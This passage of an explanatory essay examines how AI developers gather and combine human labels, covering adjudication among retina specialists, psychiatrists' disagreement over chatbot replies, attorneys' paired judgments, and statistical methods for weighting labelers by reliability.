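| Master's students, alone | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Master's students, with search | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |

Searching added 7 to 13 points at every level of education. On the newer claims, people with an elementary education who searched did as well as master's students who didn't, and slightly better than GPT-4o. On the older claims, GPT-4o did better than searchers with an elementary education. A labeler's search is most useful when the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

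Each group had only about three people, so the individual figures are rough. The claims also came from websites that debunk rumors, so some searches may have turned up the verdict. Labelers checking an obscure fact will usually have to work harder, and they may find a misleading source, such as the slide that confuses vials with ampules.

### Choosing what to send

A developer should send people the items they can judge independently of the model, using their own eyes, a published document, the result of running a program or, for questions of taste, their own preferences. These are not necessarily the items the model is least sure of.

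Suppose a developer can pay for 100 human labels and has two groups of 100 items to choose from. The first group contains difficult mathematics problems, which the model gets right 60% of the time and the available labelers 50%. The second contains photographs in which objects must be counted, which the model does correctly 85% of the time and labelers 95%. Choosing items only by how difficult they are for the model, as RLTHF does, would favor the mathematics problems and produce ten fewer correct labels, while sending labelers the photographs would produce ten more.

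To find such groups, a developer can test people and the model on a sample of each kind of task, using items whose answers have been carefully checked. The people should have the same tools and time as in the real job. As with the break-even rule, the sample should consist of items the developer would actually send. The developer should repeat the comparison with each new model, because models can improve quickly, as they did on Google's elementary questions.

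Labelers will have no way to check some items by direct observation, research or testing. If they ask a chatbot and accept its answer, the developer has paid for another model-generated answer and recorded it as a human label.

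## Passing hard cases to specialists: eye scans and mental-health advice

When labelers can't check an item by looking, searching or testing, a developer can pass it to specialists. Specialists disagree too, as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did, so the developer still has to turn several opinions into one label. Majority votes and averages are quick ways to do this. Adjudication, in which specialists discuss a disputed item until they agree or a senior colleague rules on it, is slower, but it improved the grading of photographs for diabetic eye disease. It may help less with grading chatbots' replies to people in mental distress, because psychiatrists disagreed about what a good reply should do.

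### Three specialists and a photograph of the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade it from a photograph on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative). The earliest signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, as part of developing a Google program that detects the disease. Three retina specialists first graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately.

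By consensus, the specialists found moderate or worse disease in 210 of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade. The table shows what share of those 210 the other methods caught.

| Who graded | One grader alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 88.1% |
| General ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 83.8% |

None of the six graders wrongly flagged more than 2.5% of the remaining photographs. If the three specialists had erred independently, their majority would have caught about 87% of the cases, and it did about that well. It still missed 25 photographs, 22 of which it had marked as free of disease. Overall, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising 97 and lowering 16.

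These figures depend on the consensus being correct, but the same three people produced both the votes and the consensus. A different panel might have settled on other grades. The reasons for the changes are therefore better evidence for adjudication than the percentages.

### What the discussions uncovered

A retina specialist examined 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the specialists' consensus, and assigned a likely reason to each. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms in 69. Another 39 depended on whether a mark was real damage or an artifact, such as dust on the camera lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists had graded the disease as too severe. Another 30 depended on whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage, a distinction that can separate mild disease from moderate.

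One person can usually show another an error of this kind. A grader who missed a red dot will probably agree it is there once a colleague points to it. But dust on a lens can appear in many photographs, so two graders may repeatedly make the same mistake and outvote a third who recognizes the dust.

During the discussions, the specialists also discovered that they had been applying different rules. When looking for swelling at the center of the retina, some had flagged fatty deposits up to twice as far from the center as the protocol allowed. A vote would have mixed the two definitions, but the specialists noticed the difference and reassessed the affected photographs. They also found the boundary between grades such as moderate and severe too vague, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. Afterwards, all three said they had worked more precisely than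 doctors do in everyday practice.

But adjudication misses anything that all three specialists overlooked, because they had no disagreement to discuss. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found many such oversights in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Its first labelers, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, disagreed about whether 402 sections of these answers contained a factual error. GPT-5 flagged another 389 sections in which no labeler had marked an error.

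Cecil and Freedman sent both groups, and a few other sections, to adjudicators with medical training. The adjudicators confirmed an error in 530 of the 592 sections that GPT-5 had flagged, but they read the model's comments before giving their final verdicts, which may have swayed some of them. Also sending specialists the cases a model objects to is still a practical way to bring shared oversights to their attention. A specialist's verdict isn't conclusive, however, since two medical adjudicators who judged the same section agreed only 81% of the time.

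### Better labels for a small part of the data

Google's program learned from more than 1.6 million photographs, none of which the specialists had adjudicated. The specialists adjudicated 3,737 others, which the researchers used to choose among versions of the program. They compared versions by a score called AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen photograph with the disease above one without it. Measured against the consensus grades, an earlier version scored 0.942 for moderate or worse disease, and the new one scored 0.986.

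Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of this improvement. But they also enlarged the training data, changed the network's design and combined the predictions of ten models, so adjudication can't explain the whole gain.

Better labels showed the benefit of sharper images. When the researchers scored the program against the specialists' majority vote, sharper images improved its detection of mild or worse disease by less than one point. When they used the consensus grades instead, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm is a tiny dot that may fill one pixel or less in the blurrier images but about seven in the sharper ones. The majority had often graded eyes with mild disease as healthy, so detecting these dots did little to raise the program's score against the majority vote. A developer who relied on the majority grades might have kept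 the blurrier images.

The researchers don't report how many hours adjudication took, but the three specialists together had to give about 17,000 grades for the 3,737 photographs and the 1,958 test photographs before any discussion began. Grading the training photographs the same way would have required about five million grades.

### How researchers label eye images today

Researchers still use very different procedures to grade eye scans. In a 2026 screening study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded each set of images and a senior retina specialist ruled only on their disagreements. An Italian study from the same year, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, relied on one ophthalmologist. A Thai study from 2019, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy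 severity*, accepted many grades without adjudication when the program and the local grader agreed, so a mistake they shared could be counted as correct for both.

Some standards rest on evidence about patient outcomes as well as agreement among experts. In the 2024 study *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, three experts from a center that specializes in reading retinal images graded independently, and the majority decided. They used severity scales that earlier research had linked to patients' later loss of vision, although a grader can still misapply such a scale.

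Other specialists now try to settle definitions before anyone grades an image. Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, did this for another common cause of blindness. After a round of open questions, eleven experts anonymously rated proposed rules on a nine-point scale. A rule counted as agreed only if the typical score was high and no more than 20% of scores fell outside a three-point range around it.

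The experts agreed on a scale for grading the disease and on which patients need an urgent referral. They didn't agree on whether a cross-sectional scan alone can establish changes in the eye's pigment, so Domalpally and colleagues advise developers to keep testing programs against color photographs for that feature.

### Psychiatrists rating chatbots' replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies. The psychiatrists had four, eight and thirteen years of clinical experience and specialized in adults, children or both. They practiced with the rating scales together for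 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each reply.

The raters scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities. The researchers used two coefficients to measure how closely the raters agreed. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from noise. An ICC of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

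| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | Alpha | Average score from A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
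| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every quality, but the two coefficients make it look worse than it would to a user, because both fall when the replies differ little from one another. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 for harm and another gave every reply a 5, their ICC would be zero, even though both thought the replies were safe.

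Simple percentages can mislead in the other direction, because they include agreement that happens by chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if each clinician found half of the replies desirable, but 68% if each found 80% desirable, which is only 3 to 9 points below the reported figures.

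The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these replies differed from their mean by about 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest where safety matters most. The pattern is probably real, but the difference is only about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

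### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. For each reply, psychiatrist A first asked, "could this hurt someone?" and was fairly lenient if the answer was no. Psychiatrist B worried that a cold or generic reply, even if safe, would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C thought a reply had to suit the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

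The largest gap was on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that discussion could not resolve. Part of it may have a simpler cause in the rubric's wording. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. The rubric had no score for a reply that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep. C may have followed the first half of the description for a 2, and A the second half. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately would have shown how much of the gap was real disagreement.

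Their account of C as the strictest judge also needs correcting. They took C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, but a 5 on the rubric meant no foreseeable harm. C therefore rated the replies safer than the other two raters did, but also less empathetic and worse at stating their limits.

The researchers doubt that adjudication would have helped. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and longer discussion might only have made them conform. Adjudication would also have required someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and it presumes that a right answer exists. In psychiatrist B's words, "There's no blood test for a good response." These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers never had the psychiatrists discuss their final scores. The retina specialists also looked divided until they discovered they were using different definitions.

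### What more evidence can settle

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from missing information. B said that each rater had to imagine the person receiving the reply, and might imagine someone different. Giving raters the user's age, history and access to care could bring their scores closer without changing anyone's principles.

A much larger dataset supports this explanation. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test for chatbots, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases about whether a reply met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medical facts themselves were uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement,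 however, so completing every question would leave most of that variation.

Differences between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in the marks, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The contrast with the psychiatrists may come partly from the format, because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy.

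Disagreements over facts, missing details and vague definitions are worth discussing, because someone can point to a red dot on the scan, supply the patient's age or rewrite the rule. If two experts still disagree when they have the same facts and understand the question the same way, they are probably applying different standards, and a developer has to choose which one to use.

### What averaging does to each kind of disagreement

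Averaging, like voting, corrects independent errors but not shared ones. If two retina specialists miss mild disease that a third catches, the majority grade is "none", and the average is only a third of a grade higher.

When psychiatrists apply different standards, averaging their scores can produce a rule that no one intended. Suppose A gives a chatbot's reply a 4 for boundaries with or without a reminder that it is an AI, while C gives it a 4 with the reminder and a 2 without. The average is 4 with the reminder and 3 without, so a model trained on these averages will learn to follow C's rule and add reminders, because A has no preference. The average of 3 also describes the reply poorly, since on the rubric it means a partial disclaimer and mildly over-directive advice, which neither psychiatrist saw.

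Hiring more experts would make the average steadier. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For boundaries, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of only 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent, would take 32 psychiatrists, assuming the other 29 differ from one another as much as these three did. A second panel of 32 would then give similar averages, but the averages would reflect how the profession is divided and would not show which side is right.

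### Scoring a document or choosing between two

How a question is asked also affects what experts' labels reveal. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing attorneys with a median of ten years' experience to judge documents for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as depth and precision. For half of their tasks, the attorneys scored each document against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. For the other half, they chose the better of two documents.

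| | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the document of the higher intended quality came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling the attorneys' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics gave both documents the same points on about three-quarters of the comparisons for single criteria. The paired choices were much better at telling the documents apart, and they improved further when the researchers pooled about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on a task, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts.

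The document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again, replacing the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The attorneys then chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

If length helped and hurt the excellent document equally, it accounted for about two-thirds of the attorneys' original advantage over guessing. Without the effect of length, they would have chosen the excellent document about 57% of the time, not far above the rate for rubrics. Some of that effect may have reflected sound judgment, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of what a client needs. But if the attorneys shared a bias toward longer documents, pooling their choices would have made it look like a firm expert consensus.

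Paired choices are quicker and may capture qualities that are hard to list in advance, but they don't record why an expert preferred one document. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers was visible only because they had scored boundaries separately. If they had just chosen between two replies, the developer would have seen a split vote but not the reason for it.

### Keeping the disagreement or forcing one answer

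Jafari and colleagues want developers to keep each expert's score and record the clinical approach behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds that a majority vote hides how divided the experts were. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labeled 50 difficult cancer cases, and the researchers left the oncologists' disagreements unresolved to study where expert reasoning diverges.

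The reasons for settling on one answer are mostly practical. A screening program must either refer a patient or not, and a chatbot can send only one reply. Automated tests also need an answer to compare results against. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a safety test in which clinicians rated conversations independently, then researchers combined the ratings into a clinical consensus and measured an automated judge against it. Keeping every disagreement can also preserve plain mistakes. If the retina specialists had treated each missed microaneurysm as a legitimate point of view, their program would have been harder to improve.

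Coyne's distinction between the roles of a label applies here. Whether a photograph shows a microaneurysm is a question of evidence, and adjudication is worth the effort when the answer matters. Whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI is partly a question of policy. Evidence about how users react should inform the rule, but the company, or the public it serves, still has to choose one. It can do so openly, without presenting an average as the verdict of experts.

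Either way, the developer should save the original scores and the experts' reasons, because no one can recover the scores from an average.

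## Weighting labels by what the labeler knows

A developer often has thousands of labels from people with very different levels of skill, and can't afford to have specialists redo them. One alternative is confidence weighting, which gives each label more or less influence according to how likely the labeler was to know the answer. Developers have to estimate that likelihood, which they can do by checking how often labelers agree, testing them on questions with known answers, or asking them how sure they are. If most labelers share a false belief, agreement and stated confidence can both mislead developers, but the test avoids this problem.

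### A factor for how well the labeler can tell

The standard Bradley–Terry formula treats every label as equally informative. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes using what labelers know to adjust the formula for how well their feedback is likely to match their real preferences. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well unaided.) According to the paper, labelers' gaps in knowledge are a major reason why reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness.

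Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, had already described a simple version of such an adjustment. They multiply the scores by a reliability factor, β, which can differ for every combination of labeler and pair:

P(the labeler chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

Suppose answer A's score is 2 points higher than B's.

| β | Predicted chance that the labeler chooses A |
|---|---|
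| 1 (the standard formula) | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0 (the labeler can't tell) | 50% |

As β approaches zero, the prediction approaches 50% however far apart the scores are, and either label barely changes the scores. A label's push on the scores equals β times the predicted probability of the answer the labeler didn't choose. When the right answer is 1 point ahead, a mistaken label therefore has a push of 0.73 if β is 1, but only 0.05 if β is 0.1.

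This can help a reward model score facts above length. Suppose a developer has 400 pairs, each with a short correct answer and a long wrong one. On 100 easy pairs, labelers choose the correct answer 90% of the time. On 300 hard pairs, they can't check the facts and tend to favor the longer answer, so they choose the correct one only 40% of the time. Overall, they choose the correct answer 52.5% of the time, and a reward model that treats all labels alike scores it 0.1 points higher than the wrong one. If β is 1 on the easy pairs and 0.1 on the hard ones, the gap grows to about 1.8 points. The reward model then predicts that a labeler who can judge the pair will choose the correct answer 86% of the time.

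The gain comes from the difference in β between easy and hard pairs. If the developer set β to 0.1 for every label, the scores would spread to ten times their former range, but they would fit the same choices and rank the answers in the same order.

The method therefore needs more data than an ordinary preference dataset may contain. The developer has to know who gave each label and what the pair was about, and needs some evidence of how well that person judges such pairs. The paper tested the method in a setting where labelers were likely to be unreliable, and the adjusted preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods. This is encouraging, but a language model trained on their scores could still make as many factual mistakes if the preference model can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

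A low β treats ignorance as noise, but a labeler with a misconception may choose very consistently. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what evaluators believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly. For example, if a labeler prefers an answer with an outdated dose because she thinks the dose is current, her choice is evidence that she wants correct doses. A developer could use it that way only after finding out about her mistake.

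### Learning whom to trust

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the value of expertise with simulated teachers, whose knowledge they could set exactly. Four teachers compared short clips of simulated movement, and each was reliable only in its own area. The researchers trained one program to balance a pole and another to make a figure walk. Each program can score up to 1,000.

| How the program chose a teacher | Pole balancing | Walking |
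|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most reliable teacher for each pair | 756 | 890 |

Each figure averages only five runs, and the pole results varied widely between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the walking task. The program also had access to each teacher's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with real people.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's area because the two clips belonged to different specialties. Choosing similar clips avoided this and raised the walking score to 950, but it lowered the pole score to 580, perhaps because those comparisons were less informative. A developer would face a similar problem with an answer that combined pharmacology and insurance law, since neither a pharmacist nor a lawyer could judge all of it.

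*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates the factor from the labels during training. A labeler's factor rises when their choices agree with the current scores and moves towards zero when their choices are unrelated to the scores. If their choices consistently oppose the scores, the factor becomes negative and the program uses their labels in reverse.

In one test, a simulated robot arm learned from four simulated labelers, one of whom always gave the opposite of the right answer. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time. The best of three older methods succeeded about half as often, and the other two almost never did. A consistently wrong labeler was often more useful than one who guessed, because the program could reverse the wrong labels but couldn't learn anything from the guesses.

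However, the labels alone can't show which side is wrong. Reversing every score and the sign of every factor leaves β(a − b) unchanged, so both versions fit the labels equally well. Hosseini and colleagues therefore require reliable labelers to outnumber the reversed ones. When reliable labelers did outnumber them, the method found the right direction in about 99% of simulations. If most labelers share a misconception, the program may treat their labels as correct and reverse the expert's. The researchers add that reversing a dissenter's labels is inappropriate when the disagreement comes from different values.

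Their method also gives each person a single factor, although a person can know one subject well and another badly. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) estimated reliability separately for each item in a task where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. One labeler was right on 13 of the 15 items with that person's highest estimated reliability, and on one of the 15 with the lowest. An average for this labeler would have been misleading for both groups.

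### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have estimated labelers' reliability without an answer key since 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that is still the usual starting point. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional answer.
2. Score each labeler against the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to labelers with higher scores.
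4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers and scores stop changing.

The full method stores a probability for each possible answer instead of picking one. It keeps a table of each labeler's typical errors, so it can adjust for a labeler who often marks moderate disease as mild. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes later versions that also estimate how difficult each item is.

For two-option questions on which a labeler is equally accurate whichever option is right, the weight in step 3 is the log-odds of that person's accuracy *p*:

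weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A labeler who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to choose an answer when it is right as when it is wrong. If labelers err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of each labeler's ratio is the weight of their vote. A labeler who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so their vote counts slightly in favor of the other answer.

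Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two students are each right 60% of the time. The pharmacist's weight is 2.20 and each student's is 0.41, so the pharmacist outweighs the students even when both disagree with the pharmacist, and is right in 80% of those cases. A simple majority of the three is right only 79% of the time overall, which is worse than asking the pharmacist alone. Six such students, all agreeing, would be needed to outweigh the pharmacist.

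### When four people share the same mistake

The formula requires each labeler's true accuracy. Estimates based on how often labelers agree can be very inaccurate when labelers share errors. Suppose four non-experts and one expert answer 100 two-option questions. The non-experts have the same beliefs and always give identical answers, which are wrong on 60 questions. The expert is right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of theirs.

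The non-experts form the majority on every question, so they appear to be 100% accurate when answers are scored against the majority. The expert agrees with them on 36 of the 40 questions they get right and makes the same mistake on six of the 60 they get wrong, so she appears to be 42% accurate.

| | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy | Correct weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each non-expert | 40% | 100% | −0.41 | Unlimited |
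| Expert | 90% | 42% | 2.20 | −0.32 |

The method would ignore the expert and get 40 questions right, when she alone would have gotten 90 right. Repeating the loop doesn't help, because the non-experts already match every provisional answer. If the four had made independent errors at this rate, they would have agreed unanimously on only about 16 of the 100 questions. A developer should therefore be suspicious of total agreement, although four excellent labelers would also agree nearly all the time.

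The developer can distinguish the two cases by mixing in questions with trustworthy reference labels. On 20 representative questions of this kind, the non-experts should get about eight right and the expert about 18. If the developer bases the labelers' weights on those scores, the expert's answer prevails on every question, and accuracy rises to 90%.

Even with known answers, the formula can still count one shared opinion several times. Six non-experts who always answered alike would have a combined weight of −2.43, which would outweigh the expert's 2.20. The method would then always choose the opposite of the non-experts' answer and be right on only 60 questions. To avoid this, the developer should treat such people as a single labeler.

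Twenty questions are enough to distinguish a labeler who is 40% accurate from one who is 90% accurate, but not 60% from 70%. Measuring accuracy to within about three points (one standard error) takes roughly 250 questions per labeler. The questions also have to be as hard as the real work. Their reference labels need careful checking too, because on questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a wrong reference label could penalize a labeler who knows the right answer.

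Known answers are harder to find for preference labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that a comparison of two chatbot answers typically has no true label, because people may legitimately prefer different answers. A developer can still test labelers on comparisons that depend on a fact, such as two answers that are identical except for the dose they state. This test shows whether a labeler can recognize the right dose, but not how much weight to give their taste in explanations.

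### What reliability estimates add to training

Researchers now apply these ideas to language models. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that weights each label in training by its estimated chance of being correct. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) presents an extended Bradley–Terry model that learns items' scores and crowd workers' competence together. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a similar competence factor for panels of AI judges and estimate it without human labels. Doing without human labels saves money, but agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right, as Kohli's panel showed.

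Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested a version of the Dawid–Skene method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, including experts. Their program first estimated each person's reliability and whether the most probable preference for each pair was answer A, answer B or a tie. It then discarded the ties and, during training, gave more weight to pairs on which reliable labelers agreed.

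The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization, as in the RLTHF experiments. The table shows the model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| How the researchers used the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All labelers counted equally | 43.7% |
| Pairs with the least confident labels removed | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates used to choose the preferred answer | 45.4% |
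| Extra weight for agreement, without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from choosing the preferred answers more carefully. The weighting formula never reduces a pair's weight below one half, so a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much as an evenly divided one. Removing the least confident labels achieved about half of the full method's gain on this test but slightly reduced the win rate on another.

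The full method also classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all labelers counted equally. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from discarding doubtful pairs, which doesn't require knowing who is an expert. Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, also suggest that some of the advantage doesn't depend on identifying experts. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. The method still usually helped. The researchers found systematic differences between the positions, but it is hard to see how a position could identify what a particular person knew.

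The improvement wasn't universal even on MultiPref, where Qwen2.5 7B's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the same training method. These experiments support using reliability estimates to clean up inconsistent labels. They don't test the case of an expert outnumbered by people who share a misconception, because the estimates depend on agreement.

### Asking labelers how sure they are

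Stated confidence is easier to collect than a record of past accuracy, and it can vary from one item to the next. If people were well calibrated, those who said they were 90% sure would be right 90% of the time, and that number could go directly into the log-odds formula. But someone who claims to be 90% sure and is right only 60% of the time should get a weight of 0.41 instead of 2.20.

The psychologist Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that general overconfidence is only part of the problem. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, he artificially paired people who had answered the same questions alone, and took the answer of whichever partner was more confident. This method beat the better partner on questions that most people got right, but did worse than that partner on questions that most people got wrong.

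Koriat's explanation is that people's confidence in an answer tracks how many others share it more closely than whether it is right. The considerations that make a wrong answer attractive to most people also make each of them sure of it. Weighting votes by confidence therefore improves results on questions where a simple vote already works, but adds support for the wrong answer where the vote fails. The hurried readers who approved wrong answers with full confidence are another reason to be wary of using confidence as a weight.

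A developer can correct for general overconfidence by measuring how often labelers are right at each level of confidence and using those figures as *p*. But each figure is an average over questions that labelers understand and questions that mislead them, so it will still be too high for the misleading ones. The developer usually doesn't know which questions those are.

### The answer that is more popular than people expect

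Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way around this problem in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them realize the mistake is common. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted.

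The question from Humanity's Last Exam about opened ampules could work the same way. Suppose 65 of 100 labelers say the contents keep for an hour, and on average they predict that 80% of the group will say so. The other 35 say the contents must be used immediately. They know that people confuse ampules with vials, so they predict that 75% will say an hour. The average prediction for "one hour" is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 78%.

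| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 65% | 78% |
| Immediately | 35% | 22% |

The method chooses "immediately" because it is surprisingly popular, even though most people, and probably most of the confident ones, prefer the other answer. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

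The method depends on informed people knowing that others are misinformed. Suppose the four non-experts in the earlier example are wrong and predict that 95% of the group will share their answer. If the expert recognizes the common mistake and predicts that 80% will make it, the average prediction is 92%. Only 80% actually give the wrong answer, which is less than predicted, so the method picks the expert's answer. But if she assumes that nearly everyone knows what she knows and predicts that only 10% will be wrong, the average falls to 78% and the method picks the wrong answer. Her prediction alone can change the result because the group is so small.

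A minority can also be wrong while knowing that it is a minority. If 10% of labelers believe a conspiracy theory and realize that few others do, their answer may be far more popular than the rest of the group expected. The proof behind the method rules out this case by assuming that people reason correctly from the same background knowledge about how evidence spreads. Finally, if nobody in the group knows the answer, the method can't recover it from their predictions.

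Cost is another limit, because the method needs several labelers per item and an extra judgment from each, while targeted feedback often includes only one label per item. The method makes the most sense for the small number of disputed factual questions where the developer suspects a common misconception and has no answer key.

### Labels with no judgment behind them

All of these methods assume that a label records some judgment, however poor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, especially for questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers if interviewers repeated a political question months later. People answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Including an "I don't know" option can dramatically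 change the pattern of answers.

Others form a view only when asked, and small details can change it. A treatment described as having a 90% survival rate attracts more people than one described as having a 10% death rate, although the odds are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of chatbot answers have a clear winner and that people hold stable views on them. They expect more trouble when labelers judge whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate.

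One analysis used two datasets of people's judgments of AI, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent answers were random noise, they should have mostly canceled out, so the size of the shift suggests that they lean in one direction. The shift doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better, because consistent labelers may differ from the others in their values as well as in their care.

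*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a more direct test. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer the participant had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

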